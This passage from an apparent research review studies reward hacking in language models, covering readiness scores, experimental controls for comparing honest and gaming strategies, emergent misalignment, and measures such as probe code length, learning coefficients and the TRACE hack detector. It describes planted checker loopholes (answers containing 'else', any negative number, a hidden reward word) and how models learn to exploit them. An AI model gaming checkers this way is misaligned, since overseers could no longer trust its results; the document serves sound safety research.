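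At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of hacked solutions and asked whether each one was correct, whether a limited evaluator would accept it, and how it could pass while failing the task. Two other language models graded the replies. The readiness score is the share of solutions for which each of the three replies earned at least 4 points out of 5. The researchers call the ability it measures PRIME, after the paper's title.

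The score predicted later hacking that the current hacking rate did not. Among checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time, the hacking rate after another 20 steps was 5% for those with low scores, 18% for those with medium scores and 37% for those with high scores. Checkpoints that already hacked 15% to 30% of the time but had low scores reached only 25%.

This comparison is not fully matched, because "less than 5%" includes both 0.1% and 4.9%. Scores and hacking rates both rise during training, so the high scorers were probably nearer the top of that range. A higher score also doesn't always correspond to more hacking across different models. In a comparison of model families, Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest score, 0.82, but hacked less than the other instruction-tuned models.

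In another experiment, Beigi and colleagues took a model that hacked 40% of the time and rewarded it only for correct solutions. After 80 steps its hacking rate had dropped to 3%, but its readiness score had hardly changed. When they restored the exploitable reward, the model reached a 25% hacking rate within 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run. So training a common strategy down until its rate matches that of a rare one is a poor way to equalise them.

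The share of the faster return that readiness must explain depends on the update rule. If hacking grew according to the softmax gradient at the same underlying rate both times, an initial hacking rate of 0.4% in the original run would account for the whole difference between 22 and 164 steps. Under replicator dynamics, the initial hacking rate would have to be about one in 150 million, which leaves much more for readiness to explain. A branch of the same experiment with random rewards ended with a hacking rate of 4% to 7% and a much lower readiness score. Switching that branch back to the exploitable reward would have been a cleaner test, because it would have compared two models with similar hacking rates but different readiness scores.

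*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) provides better-controlled evidence. Two identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B played a game in which they answered A or B twice. One copy's rewards depended on its answers, while the other received the same rewards in the same order whatever it answered. Both copies then learned a new version of the game, with fresh optimisers and new answer tokens.

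The copies whose rewards had depended on their answers improved faster in all eight pairs. For two of the four target sequences, they started behind by 2.4 and 0.9 percentage points but were ahead by 9.7 and 12.2 points after four updates. The copies in each pair had practised different answers, so Schulz ran a second experiment in which both copies trained on identical answers, written in advance, and received equal numbers of rewards. In all 16 pairs, the copy whose rewards followed a rule still learned a new task faster.

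To find the source of the advantage, Schulz built a linear approximation of each copy from the first experiment, using the copy's starting answers and a matrix describing how a small change in the weights affects those answers. With each copy's own matrix, the approximation predicted an advantage of 3.1 to 5.4 points, close to the real one. When both copies had the same matrix but kept their own starting answers, it predicted almost no advantage.

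The experiment used small models and an artificial game, and trained only part of each network, but it shows that a model's starting answers don't fully describe its state before training. Ready-made components from pretraining could have the same effect. Matching the models' response to a small update as well would leave almost nothing to measure, because that response is nearly the same thing as learning speed. A more practical safeguard is to start both halves of the comparison from identical copies of one checkpoint, with fresh optimisers.

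### Equal rewards in distribution

Two strategies can earn the same average reward and still be learned at different speeds. Suppose one always earns 1 point, the other earns 2 points half the time and nothing otherwise, and all other answers earn nothing. If just one answer in a GRPO group of 16 uses the reliable strategy and the rest earn nothing, that answer has an advantage of about 3.9. If that answer uses the unreliable strategy instead, its advantage is zero when it fails and still about 3.9 when it succeeds, because GRPO's normalisation cancels the size of the reward. While both strategies are rare, the unreliable one is therefore reinforced half as strongly on average.

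The experimenter therefore has to match the probability of success as well as the size of the reward. If honest attempts succeed 20% of the time and the hack always works, the scorer could withhold the hack's reward at random in 80% of cases. That proportion has to change as the model gets better at solving tasks honestly, and it may have to differ between prompts. Even then, an honest failure contains information about what to improve that a randomly withheld reward does not.

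The experiment also has to equalise the total reward of answers that use each strategy, relative to the other answers in the same group, and it is easy to match only the bonus. In one run, Prime Intellect kept its hidden reward for the word "silver" but added a visible rule against the letter v, so every answer with the hidden word broke a rule. The company reports that this change encouraged hacking, because the new rule also made it harder to raise the honest score.

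A drawback of full matching is that it also removes any effect of running cost that acts through reward. Equalising only the reward for success would keep that effect.

### Task order, swapping and repetition

Randomising the order of tasks helps prevent the sequence from favouring one strategy. A single random order can still favour one by luck, so the experimenter should use a different order for each seed and give both strategies the same order within a seed. The experimenter should also measure progress on a fixed set of prompts.

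Rewarding only the honest strategy in one run and only the gaming strategy in another removes the competition between them. In a simple case of this, Prime Intellect's planted words "copper" and "ocean" started at similar frequencies and spread at almost the same speed.

The swap is harder with real tasks. To reward only hacking, the scorer has to withhold reward from correct solutions, so the reward now depends on the detector, and the model can exploit any error in it. The result also may not carry over to normal training, where the two strategies compete, so the experiment should include a run that rewards both.

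Repeating the runs for each strategy reduces the effect of chance on the comparison. If the onset step in single runs has a standard deviation of 40% of its average, then with ten runs per strategy, only a difference of about 35% or more would be distinguishable from chance. Runs in which a strategy never reaches the threshold have to stay in the comparison, because leaving them out makes the slower strategy look faster than it is.

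Repeating the experiment with differently pretrained models tests whether familiarity explains the result, but only to the extent that their pretraining differs. Beigi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5, OLMo and Llama 3 models of similar size and found final hacking rates between 45% and 50%. All three were probably pretrained on a lot of similar public code, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their pretraining had little in common. Deliberately changing the pretraining text would be a stronger test, but much more expensive.

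### Correcting for a head start afterwards

Since matching is laborious, it is tempting to train with unequal starting rates and remove the head start by calculation. Take two runs with the same reward. In one, only gaming earns it, and gaming starts at 10%. In the other, only honest work earns it, and honest work starts at 1%. Suppose honest work takes 20 times as long to reach half of all answers. Dividing 20 by the ratio that the starting rates alone would produce gives the residual speed difference:

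| Assumed update rule | Ratio from starting rates alone | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax gradient | 8.1 | 2.5 |
| Softmax gradient with normalised advantages, groups of 16 | 5 to 6 | 3.3 to 4 |
| Softmax gradient with normalised advantages, no limit on group size | 3.7 | 5.4 |
| Replicator dynamics | 2.1 | 9.5 |
| Idealised training with GRPO's normalisation | 1.5 | 13 |

Depending on the formula, the same observation could mean that honest work is 2.5 or 13 times slower than its starting rate explains. If honest work had taken only five times as long, the choice of formula would even determine whether it seemed to spread faster or slower than its starting rate predicts. The softmax gradient would leave a residual of 0.6, meaning faster, and replicator dynamics would leave 2.4, meaning slower. None of the formulas fitted all of Prime Intellect's planted words, so none is a safe default.

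Errors in the starting rates add to the uncertainty. If the 1% came from 10 honest answers in a sample of 1,000, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%. Under the softmax gradient alone, the residual could then range from about 1.3 to 4.3.

When starting rates are closely matched, the choice of formula hardly matters. If one strategy starts at 5% and the other at 6%, the difference in learning time should be about 18% under the softmax gradient and 7% under replicator dynamics. Experimenters can correct for a mismatch of that size by calculation, but calculation is a poor substitute for matching when one strategy starts out ten times as common as the other.

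### When matching removes too much

The strongest objection to this procedure is that it may remove the effect it is meant to detect. Simplicity can speed up learning by raising a strategy's starting probability, and matching those probabilities removes that part of the effect, an error statisticians call over-control. A study of whether smoking shortens life would make the same mistake if it compared only smokers and non-smokers with equally healthy lungs.

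Suppose honest work takes 20 times as long to learn as gaming, but only twice as long when both start at the same rate. The difference in starting rates then accounts for a factor of ten. If honest work was rarer because it requires a longer chain of correct choices, that factor is partly an effect of intrinsic cost. If it was rarer because pretraining text contained few examples of it, the factor reflects familiarity. The matched experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

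Matching can also hide a strategy's intrinsic cost. When a complicated strategy is as common as a simple one, a likely reason is heavy exposure in pretraining, which may also have given the network components that speed up learning. In pairs chosen for equal starting rates, the more complicated strategies would then tend to be the more familiar ones, and their familiarity could cancel the effect of their complexity. Raising the rates by fine-tuning avoids this selection but has the problems already described.

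Matching can be defended as a way to answer the narrower question of whether reinforcement learning still favours one strategy once both are equally common. This is relevant to the claim that training favours simple strategies beyond whatever the pretrained model already does. But it doesn't tell a developer which strategy will dominate the next run, because that run will start from the unmatched rates.

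It makes sense to report the results with and without matching, along with the starting rates and how the experimenter equalised them. If gaming is learned faster only without matching, its higher starting probability is enough to explain the difference. If it is learned faster either way, something other than starting probability contributes, which could be cost or readiness. If it is learned faster without matching but slower with it, its higher starting probability more than offset a disadvantage in the unmatched runs.

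### How close existing experiments come

No published study appears to apply all seven steps to an honest and a gaming strategy. Several apply some of them:

| Study | Controls in place | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Detector, starting rates per prompt, equal rewards for a success, ten seeds, several task orders | Equal starting rates, swapped rewards |
| Prime Intellect | Exact detector, one rewarded word at a time | Equal starting rates, repeated runs, an honest strategy |
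| Beigi and colleagues | Separate test suites for honest work and hacks, several model families | Equal starting rates, equal chances of success |
| Schulz | Identical copies, equal rewards, fixed answers, many pairs | An honest and a gaming strategy |

Deng and colleagues come closest for real programming tasks, and their per-prompt samples would be a natural starting point for choosing problems with similar rates. A small version of the experiment could use Prime Intellect's setup to compare a planted word with a requirement stated in the prompt that the model initially meets as often as it uses the word. Testing two strategies with and without matching, using ten seeds for each combination, would take 40 runs. At the $0.64 the company paid for one run, the experiment would cost about $26.

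## Measuring cost without using speed

Researchers can also let training finish and measure the solution it produced, instead of matching strategies before training. The measurement then doesn't depend on how long the model took to find the solution, although the model's pretraining can still affect it.

### Two ways to learn from bad medical advice

Fine-tuning a language model on harmful examples from one narrow area, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated topics. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and experts in a pre-registered survey had failed to predict it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) investigates why it happens. A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine (the narrow solution) or to be harmful in general (the general solution).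 Both fit the training examples, but ordinary fine-tuning produces the general one.

After fine-tuning on about 6,000 examples, the model gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. To compare the general and narrow solutions, the team also needed a model that gave bad medical advice without becoming generally misaligned. Mixing in good advice on other topics did not produce one. When a sixth of the examples were bad, the model still became generally misaligned. At a dilution of 1:12, the general misalignment disappeared, but the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

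The team succeeded by penalising changes in behaviour on other topics. They minimised

(loss on the bad medical advice) + c × (KL divergence from the original model on other topics)

where c sets the strength of the penalty and the KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the original's. For the second term, GPT-4o turned the medical examples into closely parallel ones in areas such as finance, with both good and bad answers. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a weaker penalty, some models only looked narrow, and became generally misaligned when the team scaled up the weight change they had learned. The comparison uses models with a stronger penalty, which passed this test.

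The team trained three pairs of narrow and general solutions, each changing only layer 24 of a 48-layer model. Two pairs used LoRA adapters, which leave the original weights unchanged and add the product of two thin matrices. One pair had rank 1 and the other rank 32, where rank is the number of independent directions in which an adapter can change the layer. The third pair used steering vectors, each a list of numbers added to the model's internal activations.

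### Efficiency and stability

Efficiency here means reaching a low loss with a small weight change. To measure it, the researchers multiplied each finished solution by a range of scale factors and recorded the loss on the medical training data at each size. The narrow solutions typically reached their lowest loss only with a larger weight change. Even at that size, their loss was higher than that of the general solution in the same pair.

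Stability means keeping a low loss when something disturbs the weights. The researchers replaced the learned weights x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y

where y is noise at right angles to x. If y is as long as x, this rotates the weight change without altering its size. With ε = 0.5, for example, about 87% of the original x remains. At any given noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution.

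In a second stability test, the researchers removed the penalty from the narrow models and continued training. The steering vector and the adapters all changed to the general solution. Adding the penalty to a general model eventually made it narrow, which is less surprising because the penalty directly discourages general misalignment.

| | General solution | Narrow solution |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers to medical questions | About 60% | Up to 65% |
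| Misaligned answers to general questions | About 40% | 0% |
| Size of weight change at the lowest training loss | Smaller | Typically larger |
| Lowest training loss | Lower | Higher |
| Rise in loss under noise | Smaller | Larger |
| Effect on predictions of pretraining text, for the same size of change | Larger | Smaller |

The last row may help explain the others. If a small change along the general direction has a large effect on how the model predicts ordinary text, the model probably acquired that direction in pretraining. Even on medical questions, the general solution moved the model's answers about twice as far from the original as the narrow one did. The team suggest that the model represents misalignment well, so a small change towards it has unusually large effects.

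### Why this is better evidence than speed

A head start, lucky sampling or a favourable task order can affect which solution a model finds first, but none changes the loss of a finished adapter at a given size. The experiment also shows that the model can learn the narrow solution, so lack of capacity cannot explain why ordinary fine-tuning misses it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support: varying the learning schedule in search of alternative solutions produced no strong runs that were better aligned at a similar or lower training loss.

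The result is still ambiguous because the general solution both needs a smaller change and fits the data better. A better fit alone would make training favour it, even without a bias towards small or simple solutions. Gradient descent moves towards lower loss, so the drift back to the general solution is also weak evidence of simplicity.

The general solution could fit better because a narrow solution has to check whether each question is medical. Suppose a general solution always gives the training answer's next token a probability of 0.6, for a loss of 0.74 bits. A narrow solution gives it 0.7 when it recognises the question as medical, which happens 95% of the time, and 0.01 otherwise. Its average probability is higher, at about 0.67, but its average loss is 0.82 bits because the loss is very large when it fails to recognise the question. But a large language model should seldom fail to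 recognise a medical question, so this may not be the whole explanation.

The penalty may also be a cause, because it makes the narrow solution a compromise between fitting the medical data and leaving answers on other topics unchanged. A different narrow solution might therefore have fitted the data better. The restriction to one layer may matter too, because a steering vector adds the same numbers whatever the question, and the later layers have to make its effect specific to medicine.

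All these measurements are relative to one pretrained model, since an adapter's size measures distance from weights that already encode a broad idea of harmful behaviour. In slides from November 2025, Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that they did no pretraining experiments, that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis, and that they have not tested whether the measures predict how a model will generalise.

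There may be no single general solution. Soligo's team found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets had very similar internal directions for misalignment, with cosine similarities above 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found high similarity only between datasets with similar formats. In an Olmo model, the similarity was 0.77 between bad medical and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between bad medical advice and insecure code. Presenting the same content as code instead of advice greatly reduced misalignment, and format changes lowered it by 52.5% on average. The cost of becoming generally misaligned therefore depends on the training data as well as the model.

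Tests that train a model back and forth between behaviours need care too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misaligned models seemed to recover after only a few good examples, largely because response lengths differed. Once the researchers equalised the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

### The code length of a probe

Another way to measure cost is to count the bits needed to extract some information from a network. Researchers often extract information with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from the network's activations while the network stays fixed. The probe's accuracy can be misleading, because a large probe can memorise labels that the activations barely encode. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) instead counts the bits needed to transmit all the labels, including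 the bits needed to describe the probe.

They use two codes. The online code is prequential coding with the probe as the learner, so it still depends on a learning curve, though not on the network's own. The variational code avoids learning curves by paying for the probe's weights directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) + (average bits for the labels under β)

Here α is a distribution over the probe's weights that sender and receiver agree on in advance, and β is the distribution after training. The first term is small if the probe can predict well with few weights, or with weights that need little precision.

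Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo, an early pretrained language model. One probe predicted each word's part of speech. A control probe predicted tags that the researchers had assigned to words at random, so it could learn them only by memorising.

| Activations | Labels | Accuracy | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | Part of speech | 93.7% | 163 | 173 |
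| Word embeddings | Random tags | 96.3% | 267 | 302 |
| First layer above them | Part of speech | 97.5% | 85 | 96 |
| First layer above them | Random tags | 91.9% | 470 | 515 |

On the word embeddings, the probe was more accurate for the random tags than for parts of speech, but both codes needed far more bits for the random tags. Training with the variational code also removes unnecessary neurons. Of the 1,000 neurons in each of two hidden layers, it kept 33 and 49 for parts of speech, compared with 214 and 137 for the random tags. The two codes might not have given similar results, since Blier and Ollivier had found variational codes much worse than prequential ones on images.

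For reward hacking, a probe could predict from a model's activations whether a problem's checker has a loophole. A short code would mean that the model already represents this information in an accessible form. But it wouldn't show that the model uses the information, or what it takes to write the hack. The result also depends on the layer and the type of probe. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) applies the method to a different problem, explanations of how models use their context.

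### The volume of good weights

The local learning coefficient measures the complexity of the trained network itself. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it by how much room there is around a solution. Suppose training has reached a minimum of the loss. Some nearby weight settings have a loss at most ε higher, and as ε shrinks, their volume usually shrinks as

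V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. Each time the tolerance ε halves, specifying the weights takes λ more bits. A network with a low λ is simple in the sense that many combinations of weights work almost equally well.

Networks with the same number of weights can have different values of λ. If a network with two weights has the loss w₁² + w₂², halving the tolerance halves the volume, so λ = 1. If the loss is instead w₁² · w₂⁴, each weight can vary freely when the other is zero. Halving the tolerance then removes only about 16% of the volume, and λ = 1/4.

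For a real network, Lau and colleagues estimate λ by taking noisy gradient steps from the solution, with a pull back towards it, and recording the loss along the way:

λ ≈ (n / ln n) × (average loss nearby − loss at the solution)

where n is the number of training examples. With 50,000 examples, the first factor is about 4,600, so an average rise of 0.01 in the loss gives a λ of about 46. This resembles the noise test that Soligo's team used for stability, but here a theory connects the rise in loss to a number of bits.

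The estimates were accurate for deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, for which mathematicians have derived the true values. No true value is available for image networks such as ResNet18. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum gave ResNet18 a lower λ and better accuracy on new images, even when the training loss always fell to zero. For such networks, Lau and colleagues recommend only relative comparisons between models in the same context.

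The coefficient λ is especially relevant when two strategies earn the same reward. According to *Patterning* (2026), it determines which of several solutions with equal loss Bayesian learning favours. Ignoring constant factors, a solution whose λ is lower by 1 becomes n times as probable as its rival after n examples. But *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the theory is exact only for Bayesian learning and does not directly apply to gradient descent. Bayesian learning takes all possible settings of the weights into account, while gradient descent follows one path through them, so it could rarely find a particular solution even if that solution has a low λ.

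### A mouse that learns to find cheese

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with regret, the gap between a policy's average reward and the best possible average reward. In the paper's experiment, a simulated mouse looks for cheese on an 11 × 11 grid and earns more for finding it sooner. The cheese is fixed in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and can be anywhere in the other 60%.

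The researchers estimated λ for 25 independently trained networks, most of which went through three stages:

| Stage | Behaviour | Average λ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, taking the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The corner policy earns reward without pursuing the cheese wherever it is, but this is not reward hacking, because the scoring has no flaw. The estimates of λ don't use when each stage appeared, so they are independent evidence that the earlier policies were simpler in this case.

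The theory also predicts when a simple policy should give way to a better one. Bayesian learning prefers the simpler policy as long as

(difference in λ) > (n / ln n) × (difference in regret)

where n is now the number of episodes. If the corner policy's regret were 0.01 higher than that of the cheese policy, the averages in the table would put the switch at about 250,000 episodes. If the two policies had equal regret, the simpler one would remain the favourite however long training lasted.

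Simplicity alone did not determine the sequence. Elliott and colleagues kept the same mixture of episodes but raised the discount factor from 0.98 to 0.99, so that delay reduced the value of a reward slightly less. The networks then skipped the corner policy and went straight from the first stage to the third.

The coefficient λ also fell gradually late in the third stage, although the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. It therefore describes how a particular set of weights carries out a strategy, and two networks with the same strategy can have different values. A network that has trained for longer after finding its strategy may look simpler for that reason alone, so the length of training can still affect the comparison.

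The definition also requires a minimum, and a language model partway through reinforcement learning is usually not at one. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a related measure that avoids this problem, because it can use the volume of nearby weights that keep the network's behaviour almost the same, instead of those that keep the loss low. This could help compare a hack and an honest strategy before either has finished developing.

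### How much reasoning a strategy needs

None of these measures counts the computation a strategy uses each time. For models that write out their reasoning before answering, the length of the reasoning seems an obvious measure, but a model can read an answer from a hint and still write a page of plausible working. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, measure how much of the reasoning the model actually needs. Their method, TRACE, has three steps:

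1. Cut off the model's reasoning after a certain percentage and force it to answer.
2. Estimate the average reward of such early answers.
3. Repeat this for other percentages and compute the area under the resulting curve.

If early answers earn the full reward after 10% of the reasoning and nothing before that, the score is 0.9. If they need 90% of the reasoning, the score is 0.1. The researchers flag an answer as a hack if its score exceeds the model's average score before reinforcement learning.

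The tests of TRACE used maths and programming problems with planted loopholes. In maths, either the prompt contained the answer disguised as a problem number, or the checker accepted any negative number. In programming, either the prompt contained a solution, or the checker accepted any program with the word "else". For comparison, other language models served as monitors, reading the reasoning for signs of cheating. TRACE outperformed the strongest monitor by over 65% in maths, and a smaller one by over 30% in programming.

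TRACE did much better than the monitor in a test with one hacking model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on problems with and without the hidden hint. Both were measured by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector finds most hacks and raises few false alarms. On maths, TRACE came close to 1.0, while the monitor levelled off near 0.7. On programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor below 0.1. The length of the reasoning changed in much the same way in hacking and honest models, so it did not help tell them apart.

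These hacks therefore needed less reasoning than honest work, but the models did not necessarily save any computation, because they still wrote out the rest of their reasoning. The score also cannot show that hacks in general need little reasoning, because a hack that requires long reasoning would get a low score and be missed. The method does not measure computation within a single token, and a model that habitually overthinks easy problems can get a high score without cheating.

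In a further experiment, the researchers varied the effort a hack required by replacing the hint with a small calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with hints of zero to three calculation steps. The model learned to use the direct hint within a few training steps and took longer when the hint required more calculation, but it reached nearly the full reward in every case. This is some of the clearest evidence that a hack's running cost can slow its learning. But early attempts to use a harder hint are also less likely to succeed, so the experiment doesn't separate running cost from the initial success rate.

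### Cheap to run but hard to discover

Suppose a checker has a bug that makes it accept any answer containing one particular six-digit number. Writing the number takes no reasoning, so TRACE would give this hack the highest possible score. The number takes only about 20 bits to specify. But a model that includes one random six-digit number in each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing the correct one. At 256 answers per training step, as in the Qwen3-4B coding runs, it would need about 3,900 steps on average to find the number once.

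The hack would look far more costly than honest solutions if judged by learning speed. Honest solutions are much longer, but Qwen3-4B could already write them for some of those problems. If the prompt included the number, the model might learn the hack almost at once, but the hack's running cost would be the same as before.

### Whether the measures agree

| Measure | What it holds fixed | What it leaves open |
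|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Pretrained model, training data, type of adapter | Whether a better fit or a smaller change explains the result, and what other pretraining would do |
| Stability under noise | The same, plus the relative amount of noise | Whether robust solutions are simpler or only more familiar |
| Code length of a probe | Activations, labels, type of probe | Whether the network uses the information |
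| Local learning coefficient | Architecture, data, loss or regret, sampling settings | Whether gradient descent favours low values, and how much they vary between networks with the same strategy |
| Reasoning effort | Finished model, problem, written reasoning | Computation within each token, and how hard the strategy is to discover |

None of these studies tests whether the measures agree when comparing an honest strategy with a gaming one. Wang, Joshi and colleagues compare hacking with honest work, but they measure only reasoning effort. Soligo's team compare two kinds of misalignment, and Elliott's team compare stages of learning in a grid.

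An experimenter could apply several measures to the same pair of strategies, but would need to change the efficiency test. The narrow and general solutions both had to fit the same medical answers, so their losses were comparable. An honest strategy and a hack produce different answers, so an experimenter would learn little from comparing their losses. The experimenter could instead train one adapter for each strategy and compare how much reward the adapters earn at each size, since both strategies earn reward.
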